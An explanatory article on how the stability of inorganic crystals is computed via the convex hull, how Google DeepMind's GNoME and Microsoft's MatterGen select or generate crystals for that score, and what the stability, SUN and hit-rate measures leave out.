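# Computed stability as a target in AI materials discovery, and what it leaves out

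## How the stability of a crystal is computed

Computational materials discovery is the search for new solids by calculation, before anyone tries to make them in a laboratory. Artificial intelligence has sped up one branch of it, the search for new inorganic crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best-known system, Google DeepMind's GNoME, found 381,000 new stable crystals, compared with about 48,000 previously known. Nobody had made most of these crystals. "Stable" here means that a computer estimated the crystal's energy and found no combination of other known compounds with a lower energy. Developers of such systems now judge their results mainly by the number this test produces, the energy above the convex hull.

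### Crystals and the databases that list them

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern. Inorganic crystals include salts, oxides, minerals, metals and alloys, and exclude, roughly, anything built on a carbon skeleton. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit cell as the smallest repeating unit that captures a crystal's structure and symmetry. The cell is a box described by three edge lengths, three angles and a list of the atoms inside, and copies of it stacked in every direction form the whole crystal. The cell of table salt is a cube a little over half a nanometre wide, containing four sodium and four chlorine atoms.

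A crystal's space group is the set of movements, such as rotations, reflections, inversions and shifts, that leave the crystal looking the same. There are 230 possible space groups. Positions that these movements carry into one another make up one crystallographic site. All the sodium in table salt occupies one site and all the chlorine another. Suppose a chemist replaces half of the sodium with potassium. If the two metals scatter at random over the old sodium positions, they share a site, which crystallographers call site disorder. If they form a fixed alternating pattern, some movements that used to carry sodium onto sodium now carry it onto potassium. Those movements are no longer symmetries, so the crystal drops to a space group with fewer of them.

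Composition and structure together define an inorganic crystal. Different structures with the same composition are called polymorphs, such as graphite and diamond, which are both made of carbon. Hundreds of compounds can also share one arrangement of atoms, with different elements at the atomic positions. This arrangement is called a prototype, or structure type.

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is the main catalogue of structures that experimenters have reported, going back to 1913. FIZ Karlsruhe, the German institute that runs it, counted 335,032 structures in 2026. According to the institute's *About ICSD*, an entry needs a fully specified composition and atomic coordinates that researchers either determined or could derive from a known structure type. Since 2017 the editors have also admitted calculated structures from peer-reviewed journals. These made up 35,221 of the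 327,833 entries in the second release of 2025, and the editors keep them separate so that users can leave them out.

A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California launched the Materials Project, a free database of computed data, in 2011. Its staff took structures from the ICSD and other collections, added hypothetical ones, and calculated the properties of each. Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project*, reported 178,627 materials and wrote that the database covers most ICSD compounds with a fixed composition. Berkeley Lab (2026) later reported more than 200,000 materials and 650,000 registered users. Google DeepMind trained its first GNoME models on the database, and Microsoft used it to train MatterGen, a model that generates crystals directly.

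### From atoms to a formation energy

The energies in the Materials Project come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that approximates the energy of an arrangement of atoms. An exact calculation would have to track how every electron affects every other, which takes too much computation for all but very small systems. DFT instead uses the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, which in principle determines the lowest possible energy. The part of the energy that covers how electrons avoid each other has no known exact formula, so researchers use an approximation called a functional. Different families of functionals give somewhat different energies for the same crystal.

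A researcher supplies a unit cell with an element at each position. The program computes the energy and the force on every atom, moves the atoms and the walls of the cell slightly along those forces, and repeats this until the forces nearly vanish. The result is a relaxed structure and its total energy.

The total energy by itself is of little use, because DFT energies have no meaningful absolute scale. Only differences count, and the basic difference is the formation energy: the energy of a compound minus that of its elements in their reference forms, per atom. For a compound with total energy E that contains nᵢ atoms of each element i, and N atoms in all,

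ΔE_f = (E − Σ nᵢμᵢ) / N

where μᵢ is the energy of one atom of element i in its reference form, for instance metallic barium or oxygen gas. The worked case in the Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* is barium titanate, BaTiO3. One takes its total energy, subtracts the energies of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms, and divides by five. The usual unit is the electronvolt (eV) per atom, or the thousandth part of it, the meV.

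A negative formation energy means that the elements release energy when they combine. To be stable, a compound must also be unable to lower its energy by decomposing into other compounds, which is a much stricter test. Bartel notes in *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids* that people sometimes call a compound stable because its formation energy is negative. Of the 85,014 Materials Project entries Bartel examined, each the lowest-energy structure at its composition, about 55 per cent had a negative formation energy but would still have lowered their energy by decomposing.

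### The convex hull, worked through

The convex hull compares a compound with all competing phases at once. A hypothetical system of two elements, A and B, shows how it works.

Compounds of two elements, A and B, can be plotted on a graph. The horizontal axis gives the fraction of atoms that are B, from 0 for pure A to 1 for pure B. The vertical axis gives the formation energy per atom, which is zero by definition for both pure elements. If researchers know one compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.50 eV/atom, its point lies halfway along the horizontal axis at a height of −0.50.

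If a sample consists of grains of two different phases, its energy per atom is the weighted average of theirs, so its point lies on the straight line between their points. For example, a sample in which one atom in four is B could have half its atoms in pure A and half in AB. Its energy would be the average of 0 and −0.50, which is −0.25 eV/atom.

If DFT gives a single compound with that composition, A3B, a formation energy of −0.27 eV/atom, its energy is 20 meV/atom below that of the mixture. A3B cannot lower its energy by separating into A and AB, so it counts as stable. The lowest line through the points now runs from A to A3B, then to AB and up to B. This line is the convex hull, and it has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath all the points.

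Someone later computes a third compound, A2B, and finds −0.40 eV/atom. The old hull stood at about −0.35 at that composition, where one atom in three is B, so A2B lies below it and becomes part of a new hull. The new hull runs straight from A to A2B and passes through −0.30 at the composition of A3B. This is the energy of a mixture with three quarters of its atoms in A2B and one quarter in pure A. A3B, still at −0.27, is now 30 meV/atom above the hull, so by calculation it should break up into A2B and A.

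| Compound | Fraction of B | Formation energy (eV/atom) | Energy above the hull before A2B (meV/atom) | Energy above the hull after A2B (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3B | 0.25 | −0.27 | 0 | 30 |
| A2B | 0.33 | −0.40 | unknown compound | 0 |
| AB | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The energy above the hull is the vertical distance from a compound's point down to the envelope. It is zero for every compound computed to be stable, whether barely or safely so. To tell these cases apart, Bartel recommends the decomposition energy, which measures a stable compound against the hull that would exist without it. Before A2B was found, A3B had a decomposition energy of −20 meV/atom and AB had one of −320 meV/atom. With A2B on the hull, the decomposition energy of AB changed to −200 meV/atom, while its energy above the hull stayed at zero. Bartel cites a rule of thumb that chemists can measure such energies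 in the laboratory to within about 22 meV/atom.

A3B kept the same structure and formation energy in this example, but a competing phase was added to the comparison. Computed stability therefore depends on which other phases are known, and a compound can lose it without changing. As long as the energies stay fixed, a new phase can lower the hull but never raise it, so a compound above the hull will stay above it however many phases researchers add. A compound on the hull may later end up above it.

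Compounds often lose their stable status when researchers discover new competitors. Merchant and colleagues report that GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 materials that earlier databases had listed as stable, and they expect later discoveries to displace some of GNoME's. Bartel notes that a compound's decomposition energy as of 2021 may be different by 2031, and that a change is more likely for compounds with more elements because researchers have explored a smaller share of their possible competitors.

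The hull also moves when the database's own staff revise their energies, so a claim that a compound is stable is incomplete without the name of a database and a date. In May 2021 the Materials Project changed the corrections it adds to raw DFT results. Its *Database Versions* warns that formation energies had shifted for many compounds without any new data, and that some compounds of three or more elements might look less stable only because the software had failed to work out the charges on their atoms. The overall error against experiment fell by 7 per cent. In the release of June 2026 the staff added 74,052 GNoME crystals, for a total of about 117,000, and they have begun to recompute the core of the database with a newer functional.

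The hull is constructed the same way for more than two elements. With three elements, the compositions form a triangle, the hull is a surface of flat facets over it, and a compound may break up into three phases at once. The number of competing phases grows quickly with the number of elements. For strontium, iron, molybdenum and oxygen alone, the ICSD contains more than 100 distinct materials that a new compound must be compared with. Comparing a candidate only with the simple two-element oxides that chemists use as starting powders would take less work, but it would make the candidate look more stable than it is. In the Materials Project, 91 per cent of four-element compounds have at least one compound of three or more elements among the phases that determine their stability.

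Polymorphs are different structures with the same composition, so they appear one above the other on the graph, and only the lowest can lie on the hull.

### Zero temperature and perfect order

At a given temperature T and pressure P, a closed system minimises its Gibbs energy, G = E + PV − TS, where V is volume and S is entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are available to the system. For solids at ordinary pressure, the PV term is tiny. At absolute zero the TS term also vanishes, and G reduces to E, the energy that DFT calculates. The standard hull therefore applies at zero temperature, and the Materials Project describes its phase diagrams as valid for 0 K and 0 atmospheres. Researchers sometimes add entropy terms, but calculating the entropy of atomic vibrations is slow, and large screening projects normally leave these terms out.

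DFT calculations also assume that the crystal is ordered. A DFT program repeats the unit cell exactly, so every position in it must hold one definite element, and a site that is half sodium and half potassium cannot be represented directly. Horton and colleagues explain that the Materials Project handles a disordered compound by building an ordered approximation, in which the elements are assigned to particular positions, and that there is more than one way to do this. The cells are also usually small, because the amount of computation DFT requires rises steeply with the number of electrons.

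The hull describes only equilibrium. It shows which changes would lower the energy, but not how fast they would happen. Diamond is higher in energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts indefinitely because its rearrangement into graphite is immeasurably slow. Materials that lie above the hull but can exist because they decompose slowly are called metastable.

### Why researchers score crystals this way

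The energy above the hull is practical for ranking a million candidate crystals because it takes little computation per candidate. Other people have already computed the energies of the competing phases, so a new candidate needs only one relaxation and a lookup, provided that the researcher uses the same functional and settings as the database. Without those shared energies, a single candidate in a chemical system with many competing phases could require a hundred further calculations.

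The procedure is also automatic. The Materials Project publishes the code that builds the hull, and two groups that start from the same structure and the same release should get the same answer without relying on a chemist's judgment. Unlike most other properties of solids, computed stability can be compared across chemistries, because a nitride and an alloy are scored in the same unit with the same zero.

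Computed stability is based on thermodynamics, unlike an arbitrary score. If the energies were exact and the list of phases complete, a compound on the hull at zero temperature would have no lower-energy combination of phases to decompose into. Bartel calls thermodynamic stability the main indicator of whether a compound can form and will persist.

The alternatives are awkward to train a model on. Bartel points out that whether a laboratory can make a compound is a yes-or-no property, with no gradations to learn from, and that chemists rarely publish their failures. Computed stability comes in degrees, and DFT can calculate it for unstable compounds as well as stable ones. Formation energy suits machine learning especially well because it depends only on the crystal. A model can learn to predict it from the structure, and a short program can then compare the crystal with the other phases.

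### Stability, synthesis, novelty and use

People can easily mistake a high score on this measure for other properties they want in a new crystal, so four properties need to be distinguished.

A crystal has *computed stability* if its DFT energy lies on the convex hull. The calculation normally assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at zero temperature, and the result always depends on which phases are known so far.

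*Synthesizability* is whether chemists can make a compound in a laboratory by some available route. It depends on energy, the speed of competing reactions and the choice of starting materials. As a result, chemists have made many metastable compounds but still struggle to make some that lie on the hull.

A compound is *novel* if it differs from everything already reported by more than a trivial variation. Novelty therefore depends on which compounds are used for comparison and how large a difference is required. For example, a crystal may be absent from a database even though a chemist would immediately recognise it as a known structure with one element replaced by a neighbour in the periodic table.

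*Usefulness* is whether a compound has a property that serves a purpose, such as conducting lithium ions in a battery. The energy above the hull does not measure this, and a compound that is stable, new and easy to make may still have no use.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, a response to the GNoME paper, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked that predictions of new materials be credible, novel and useful. A prediction is credible if experimenters should be able to make the proposed structure and composition. It is novel if it is more than a trivial extension of known compounds, and useful if there is some evidence of utility. They call a substance a compound until it has shown some function, and only then a material. In their view, the GNoME paper therefore listed proposed compounds and no new materials.

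Computed stability is evidence that a proposed crystal could exist, so it bears on the first of the three demands but is not itself one of them. The first demand is stricter than computed stability, because a laboratory might make the right composition with its atoms arranged differently from the structure that DFT evaluated.

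## How GNoME selected crystals for computed stability

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is a procedure for finding crystals on the convex hull. Merchant and colleagues altered known crystals to produce candidates, used a neural network to estimate which would be stable, calculated the energies of those it picked with DFT, and fed the results into the next round. They ran six rounds. After generating the candidates, they selected among them by energy alone.

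### Generating candidates

The team began with two databases of DFT results, the Materials Project as of March 2021 and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) as of June 2021. A structural pipeline modified the crystals in these databases, and a compositional pipeline started from chemical formulas without structures.

The simplest modification is full substitution, which replaces every atom of one element with an atom of another. Replacing all the titanium in barium titanate, BaTiO3, with zirconium gives BaZrO3, which has the same atomic arrangement. The method works because chemically similar elements often form compounds with the same structure. A statistical model fitted to known compounds estimated the probability that one ion could replace another, and the program tried the swaps with a probability above a cutoff.

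The team introduced symmetry-aware partial substitution, or SAPS, to produce crystals in which a new metal takes only some of the titanium positions, which full substitution cannot do. For example, if a cell of barium titanate holds two titanium atoms (Ba2Ti2O6), replacing one with zirconium gives Ba2TiZrO6. Larger cells offer many ways to choose which atoms to replace, but many of those choices give the same crystal in a different orientation. SAPS uses the symmetry of the parent crystal to group equivalent atoms, tries every degree of replacement from one atom to all of them, and keeps only the distinct patterns. Its output is always an ordered crystal, although in a real sample the two metals might be distributed randomly over the same sites.

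The structural pipeline produced more than a billion candidates over the six rounds.

In the compositional pipeline, a network predicted how close to the hull a crystal could come, given only its formula. For every formula predicted to be within 50 meV/atom of stability, the team generated 100 random structures using ab initio random structure searching (AIRSS). This method places atoms at random within sensible limits of symmetry and volume, pushes apart those that overlap, and relaxes the result with DFT. AIRSS can find arrangements that resemble no known crystal, but many of its attempts fail. The team tried starting volumes from 0.4 to 1.2 times an estimate based on atomic radii, but for some formulas only a few of the 100 relaxations converged, and the team could not find out why.

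### Predicting, filtering and checking

The network that scores structures treats a crystal as a graph. Every atom is a node, and an edge joins any two atoms less than 4 ångströms (0.4 nanometres) apart. Each node starts with numbers that encode its element, and each edge with numbers that encode its length. The network then makes several passes, and in each one every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. After three passes, a node carries information about atoms three steps away. A last layer turns the combined numbers into a predicted energy. The team first trained this network on about 69,000 materials from a 2018 snapshot of the Materials Project. Its average error was 21 meV/atom, compared with 28 meV/atom for earlier work on the same task.

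The network was trained on relaxed crystals, but crystals made by substitution have not yet relaxed. For example, zirconium is larger than titanium, so a cell that fits barium titanate is too small for the zirconium version, and the energy at that size comes out too high. Merchant and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They evaluated each candidate at 20 volumes between 80 and 120 per cent of the original and kept the lowest energy. They trained ten networks, took the median prediction, and used the spread as a measure of uncertainty. They also kept any candidate with a predicted energy no more than 50 meV/atom above the hull, to avoid discarding crystals that would turn out stable after relaxation.

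For each composition, only the structure with the lowest predicted energy normally went on to DFT. The calculations followed the Materials Project's settings almost exactly, so the new energies were comparable with the project's existing ones. Calculations for magnetic crystals always started with the atoms' spins aligned, because trying other arrangements would have taken too much computation at this scale.

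GNoME used the DFT results from each round in the next, training new networks on the energies and making further substitutions in the stable crystals to generate new candidates.

The compositional networks needed a different fix. The energy assigned to a formula is that of the lowest-energy structure found for it. If most of the random structures for a formula fail to relax, the lowest energy found may be far above the true minimum, and the network learns a value that is too high. The team therefore set aside the Materials Project data and trained only on formulas for which at least ten random structures had finished relaxing. The average error fell to 40 meV/atom, from 60 meV/atom for the same kind of network on the Materials Project data.

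### What counts as a hit

The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that the network predicted to be stable and that DFT then placed on or below the hull of the Materials Project. Across the six rounds it rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent for the structural pipeline, and from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent for the compositional pipeline. At 6 per cent a researcher needs about 17 DFT relaxations for each stable crystal, and at 80 per cent little more than one. The compositional rate is not directly comparable, because each trial is a formula with 100 random structures. At 33 per cent, one stable crystal takes about three formulas, or up to 300 relaxations.

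The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Merchant and colleagues give 1 per cent for previous work. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), compares the final 80 per cent with under 10 per cent for GNoME's own early rounds, and with about 50 per cent for the best earlier models on Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for predicting stability. The gain is eightyfold over previous work and less than twofold over the best earlier models on the benchmark. The benchmark is the fairest test of the network against its rivals, since outsiders set it. The other two comparisons describe the savings in computation across the whole search.

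The hit rate measures agreement between the networks and DFT. The networks were trained on DFT energies and their predictions were also checked against DFT, so an error common to all the DFT calculations would not lower the rate.

The candidates changed between rounds as well as the networks, because each round added the newly found stable crystals as parents. Part of the rise in the hit rate may therefore come from searching near crystals that had already passed. Tests on compositions the networks had never been trained on are better evidence that the networks themselves improved. The team assigned each formula, with all its structures, to either training (85 per cent) or testing (15 per cent), because a random split of the structures would have put near-copies on both sides. The final error was 11 meV/atom on relaxed structures. In a harder test, on random structures for 10,000 randomly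 chosen formulas, the error also kept falling as the training set grew.

### Loosening the chemical rules

Earlier searches limited the number of candidates with rules from chemistry. The GNoME team could loosen several of these rules once a neural network could estimate energies with little computation.

They began with the statistical model that chooses substitutions. It gives the probability that the ions in one list, X, can stand in for those in another, X′:

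p(X, X′) ≈ exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(X, X′)) / Z

Each fᵢ is 1 if a particular pair of ions occurs in the comparison and 0 if it does not. The weight λᵢ is positive for pairs that often replace each other in known compounds and negative for pairs that rarely or never do, and Z scales the result to a probability. A pair with a weight of −3 multiplies the probability by about 0.05. Merchant and colleagues raised every negative weight to zero, so these pairs no longer lower the probability. They also counted only the positions where the two lists differ, because the original version gave low scores to any compound with an uncommon element, even one that stayed in place. They kept swaps with a probability above 0.001. They describe these settings as a compromise, since trying every possible swap would have produced an unmanageable number of candidates.

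The GNoME team also relaxed the rule of charge balance. In an ionic compound the positive and negative charges must cancel, as the +1 of sodium cancels the −1 of chlorine in table salt. Early experiments with SAPS kept only candidates whose charges could cancel when each element took one of its common charges. The team later dropped this condition to get more candidates. In the compositional pipeline they only loosened the equivalent rule, allowing up to two elements in a formula to have charges between their usual values. They note that a strict rule would miss Li15Si4, a real compound of lithium and silicon whose usual charges do not cancel.

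To select for new crystals, the team allowed substitutions only into compositions that appeared in neither the Materials Project nor the OQMD. They could instead have compared structures with matching software, but it can fail to recognise that two crystals are similar. Comparing formulas avoids that failure, but it excludes new polymorphs of known compositions. It also lets through trivial variations that the databases lack, such as Na3KCl4, which is table salt with a quarter of its sodium replaced by potassium.

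These rules drew on chemical knowledge that did not come from DFT. Some of that knowledge was wrong or too narrow, as Li15Si4 shows, and a search that only repeats familiar swaps will find mostly familiar compounds. But the rules could exclude an unlikely crystal regardless of its computed energy. With fewer such rules, GNoME relied more on computed energy to exclude crystals that cannot exist.

Partial substitution (SAPS) was the most productive of these methods. The team traced each stable crystal back through its chain of parents to an original database entry, and attributed 232,477 of the 381,000 stable crystals, or 61 per cent, to SAPS. They take this as evidence that the method made the search more diverse, and they count more than 45,500 new prototypes among the results. The 61 per cent share also means that most of the stable crystals came from replacing some of an element's atoms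 in a crystal already in the pool.

The wider search also led to compounds with more elements. The training data only included crystals with at most four elements, but the networks accurately predicted the energies of crystals with five and six. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the work at DeepMind, told reporters that such materials "have proven to be difficult for human scientists", according to Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023). In the same article, Keith Butler, a materials chemist at University College London who was not involved in the project, stressed that discovery means looking where nobody has looked before. The hull is also least complete in those regions, so a crystal can reach it more easily.

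Merchant and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were merely filling in an empty part of the hull. They compared the decomposition energies of their four-element crystals with those of four-element crystals in the Materials Project and found similar distributions. The comparison is a fair reply for four-element crystals, which earlier databases already covered to some extent, but a weaker one for crystals with five or six elements.

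### Counting the crystals

The totals reported for GNoME count different things. The largest, 2.2 million, is the number of structures that lie below the hull as it was before the project. When the team recomputed the hull with all of these structures included, so that they were also compared with one another, 381,000 of them, about one in six, were on it.

The new hull holds 421,000 crystals, of which GNoME added 381,000 and about 40,000 are older entries that remained on it. To measure progress elsewhere, the team took a new snapshot of outside databases in July 2023 and ran about 216,000 DFT calculations at consistent settings. The number of stable crystals from all other sources had grown from 35,000 to 48,000 over the two years in which GNoME made its additions.

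DeepMind published the stable crystals as a downloadable list. In early 2024, Cheetham and Seshadri found 384,870 entries in it, slightly more than the rounded figure in the paper. They also looked at a collection of 2,047 entries in the GNoME Explorer, a section of the Materials Project website. Criticism of "the GNoME database" from that period may refer to either collection.

In August 2024, Google DeepMind expanded the list to include every crystal within 1 meV/atom of the hull, more than 520,000 in all, according to the notes to its public repository, *Materials Discovery* (2023). At least 135,000 of these crystals therefore sit slightly above the hull. Laboratory measurements are accurate to about 22 meV/atom, so they cannot distinguish these crystals from their neighbours on the hull. The larger list gives researchers a fuller picture of each chemical family, but a crystal's presence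 in it no longer shows that the crystal was computed to be stable. Users have to check its decomposition energy.

| Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Structures below the hull of earlier databases | Merchant and colleagues |
| 381,000 | New crystals on the hull after all discoveries were added | Merchant and colleagues |
| 421,000 | All crystals on that hull, old and new | Merchant and colleagues |
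| 384,870 | Entries in the published list, early 2024 | Cheetham and Seshadri |
| 2,047 | Entries in the GNoME Explorer, early 2024 | Cheetham and Seshadri |
| Over 520,000 | Crystals within 1 meV/atom of the hull, since August 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| About 117,000 | GNoME crystals in the Materials Project, June 2026 | Materials Project |

### Public claims and stated problems

In DeepMind's announcement, Merchant and Cubuk wrote that the crystals they were releasing "have the highest chance of successfully being made in the lab". This goes further than the calculations, because no step of the loop estimates that chance. The claim depends on a link between stability and synthesis that Merchant and colleagues described more cautiously in the paper, where computed stability is "often linked with experimental realizability". The announcement also cites 736 predicted crystals that other groups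 had made independently. These show that chemists can make some of GNoME's crystals, but establishing that the released ones have the highest chance would also require the success rate for crystals that the loop rejected.

According to the announcement, the 2.2 million crystals are equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. This figure seems to be based on the previous decade, when computational methods found 28,000 stable materials, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take about 790 years. But the 28,000 are crystals on the hull, whereas most of the 2.2 million are not on the new one. Finding the 381,000 that are on the new hull would take about 136 years at the same rate, or roughly 60 years at the faster pace of 2021 to 2023, when other researchers added 13,000 in about two years.

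Merchant and Cubuk also wrote that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity". The evidence for viability is a set of computational screens for particular uses, such as conducting lithium in batteries, which cover only a fraction of the list. Elsewhere in the announcement they are more careful, acknowledging that new technologies will depend on the ability to manufacture the crystals. Berkeley Lab said in its own announcement that day that the data "may be valuable" to people looking for new materials.

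The paper's conclusion has a short list of problems that remain before anyone can apply the results. Merchant and colleagues name four:

- *Competing polymorphs.* A crystal can change from one arrangement of atoms to another, for instance on heating, so the arrangement with the lowest energy at absolute zero may not be the one that forms in a furnace.
- *Dynamic stability.* The forces on the atoms can vanish in an arrangement that is balanced like a pencil on its tip. A slight vibration then moves the atoms somewhere else, and only a calculation of the vibrations can reveal this.
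- *Configurational entropy.* This is the part of the entropy that comes from the number of ways to distribute elements over the positions in a crystal. It favours random mixing, and more strongly at higher temperatures.
- *Synthesizability.*

The caveat about configurational entropy matters most for SAPS, which proposes one ordered arrangement where many are possible. How much it matters depends on the elements. Two metals with very different sizes or charges may well take separate sites, while two nearly identical ones are less likely to. The problem could affect a large part of the list, since 61 per cent of the stable crystals were attributed to SAPS, and the loop had no step to detect it.

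The repository also has a notice that the data are "for theoretical modeling only". Because the same notice warns against medical use and disclaims all warranties, it reads as standard legal protection and is weak evidence that the scientists believed less than the announcement claimed.

### GNoME since 2024

DeepMind has published little more about GNoME. In mid-2025 the repository still listed three items as upcoming: the reference structures and search paths, the code for training the models, and further properties of the materials. The search paths would let outsiders see which known crystal each entry came from and check the count for SAPS.

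The Materials Project has done most of the visible work on the data. Its staff withdrew the original 2,047 GNoME entries in December 2024 and began to replace them with crystals recalculated using a newer functional. They added 15,483 that month, about 30,000 in April 2025, and 74,052 in June 2026. When a user asked in a forum thread why so few of the 381,000 crystals had appeared (Ballmer, in *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*), staff replied that they were first releasing about 119,000 that were stable with the newer functional. They intend to add the rest later. For now, the Materials Project includes less than a third of the stable crystals that DeepMind announced.

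DeepMind's newer plans for materials centre on an automated laboratory in the United Kingdom, which Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) announced in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* and which was to open in 2026. The researchers would build it around Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and its robots would make and examine hundreds of materials a day. Its targets include superconductors, as Fortune (2025) also reported. The announcement does not mention GNoME, even in its list of scientific models that DeepMind will offer to British researchers. If the laboratory works as planned, it will test candidates by making them and measuring their properties, which the 2023 loop never did. It had still not opened in February 2026. In *Google DeepMind abrirá en Reino Unido su primer laboratorio de IA*, the Spanish news agency EFE quotes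 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, as saying that the company planned to open it that year.

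## Generative models scored and rewarded for stability

GNoME produced candidates by altering known crystals or placing atoms at random, then discarded most of them. Other researchers have built neural networks that generate a new crystal directly, giving its cell, its elements and the position of every atom. Metni and colleagues describe this as inverting the usual workflow, because the model should propose structures that meet the requirements from the start. These models need no parent crystal, and users can request a crystal with a particular property. But developers still use GNoME's measure, the share of outputs that lie on or near the convex hull, and some now train their models to raise that share.

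### How MatterGen generates a crystal

Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model, the type used in most image generators. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) added noise to real crystals in small steps until they were unrecognisable, then trained a network to undo the steps. The trained network can start from pure noise and produce a crystal that was not in its training data.

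Each part of a crystal needs its own kind of noise:

- *Elements.* The program replaces atoms with blanks, one after another, until no element is left.
- *Positions.* Every atom shifts by random amounts until all positions are equally likely. Because the cell repeats, an atom that leaves through one wall re-enters through the opposite one.
- *The cell.* Its edges and angles drift towards a cube with the average atomic density of the training data.

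To generate a crystal, MatterGen starts from a roughly cubic box of blank atoms in random places. At each step it slightly adjusts the box and the positions and fills in some of the blanks. The network's design guarantees that rotating a crystal rotates the proposed changes with it, so the network does not have to learn this from examples. MatterGen also chooses the formula. An earlier model, DiffCSP, needed the user to supply the elements in advance, according to *Are diffusion models ready for materials discovery in unexplored chemical space?*

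Zeni and colleagues trained the network on 607,683 structures of up to 20 atoms from the Materials Project and Alexandria, a large database of computed crystals. All of these structures had passed a test of computed stability. The basic model learns about stability only through these examples, because its training rewards resemblance to them and never measures the energy of the structures it generates.

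Steering takes a second round of training. The team inserted small adjustable components, called adapters, into each layer of the network and trained them on crystals labelled with a property, such as magnetic density. At generation time the network makes two predictions for each step, s₀ without the label and s₁ with it, and the program combines them:

s = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀)

With γ = 1, the step follows the labelled prediction. A larger γ amplifies the difference the label makes, which pushes the crystal more strongly towards the target. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

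Energy above the hull can also be used as the label. In one test, the team set it to zero, generated crystals with MatterGen in 27 chemical systems, and compared the results with those of element substitution and random structure searching, the two methods GNoME had used. In five-element systems, MatterGen found more structures on the hull from 10,240 samples than either substitution from about 70,000 or random searching from 600,000. In three- and four-element systems, substitution was about as efficient or better. All three methods used a learned model of energies to filter candidates before DFT, so MatterGen replaced GNoME's source of candidates but not its filtering.

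### The SUN rate

Developers compare these generators by their SUN rate, the share of generated crystals that are stable, unique and novel. Each crystal x gets a 1 or a 0 on each count, and its score is the product:

SUN(x) = S(x) · U(x) · N(x)

The model's SUN rate is the average over all its samples. Zeni and colleagues set the three conditions as follows:

- *Stable:* after relaxation with DFT, the crystal lies no more than 100 meV/atom above the hull of a reference set of 850,384 structures, drawn from the Materials Project, Alexandria and the ICSD.
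- *Unique:* it matches no other crystal that the same model generated.
- *Novel:* it matches nothing in the reference set, which for this purpose also includes 117,652 disordered structures from the ICSD.

"Stable" is much looser here than in GNoME's hit rate, which counted only crystals on or below the hull. Many later papers therefore call the looser measure mSUN, with an m for metastable, and keep SUN for the strict version. The 100 meV/atom allowance is four to five times the laboratory measurement error Bartel cites.

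The two-element system of A and B shows how much the score depends on the threshold and the reference. Suppose a model generates five different crystals. A small database lists only the elements and AB, which has a formation energy of −0.50 eV/atom. A larger one also lists A2B, at −0.40 eV/atom, in the same structure as one of the model's crystals.

| Generated crystal | Formation energy (eV/atom) | Above the small database's hull (meV/atom) | Above the larger database's hull (meV/atom) |
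|---|---|---|---|
| A3B | −0.27 | −20 | 30 |
| A2B | −0.40 | −67 | 0, but already known |
| A4B | −0.15 | 50 | 90 |
| A3B2 | −0.33 | 70 | 110 |
| AB3 | −0.13 | 120 | 120 |

With the small database and a threshold of 100 meV/atom, four of the five crystals pass, a rate of 80 per cent. With a threshold of zero, only A3B and A2B pass, and the rate falls to 40 per cent. With the larger database, the rate at the loose threshold is 40 per cent, because A3B2 now lies too high and A2B is no longer novel. The rate at the strict threshold is zero.

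Zeni and colleagues ran DFT on 1,024 crystals generated by MatterGen and found that 78 per cent were within 100 meV/atom of the Materials Project's hull, and 13 per cent were below it. Against their larger reference set, the figures were 75 per cent and 3 per cent. The larger set therefore made little difference at the loose threshold but a large difference at the strict one.

All of the first 1,000 crystals MatterGen generated were unique, but after ten million only 52 per cent were. A rate measured on a thousand samples therefore overstates what a user would get from a large run.

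### Replacing DFT with a learned potential

Relaxing thousands of crystals with DFT for every model takes too much computation, so most groups now use a machine-learned interatomic potential, a neural network trained on DFT results. It predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, and runs orders of magnitude faster than DFT. Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of inorganic materials*, point out that such potentials can be no more accurate than DFT and may struggle with metastable phases and highly disordered systems.

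In *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Walsh (2025) compared a potential with DFT on 1,000 generated crystals and found errors below 100 meV/atom for those near the hull. They consider this close agreement, but the threshold is also 100 meV/atom, so an error close to that size could put a crystal on the wrong side of it. The public benchmark LeMat-GenBench reduces this risk by counting a crystal as metastable only if at least two of three potentials agree.

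Park and Walsh scored 10,000 unrelaxed crystals per model. MatterGen reached an mSUN rate of 41.0 per cent, slightly above the 38.6 per cent its developers had obtained with DFT and relaxation. Chemeleon1, an earlier model from Walsh's group, reached 32.3 per cent, and the first version of its successor, Chemeleon2, 15.9 per cent. When they trained the models on MP-20, a set of about 45,000 small crystals from the Materials Project, MatterGen's rate fell to 24.5 per cent and Chemeleon2's to 7.6 per cent. The amount of training data can therefore matter as much as model design.

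### A continuous version of the score

Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, argue that the usual score is too coarse because a crystal 110 meV/atom above the hull gets the same zero as one at 1,000 meV/atom. They call the hull energy "just a computable proxy" and report that about 20 per cent of the crystals in the Materials Project that chemists have made lie above the usual threshold. A strict cut-off may therefore remove novel crystals that a laboratory could make.

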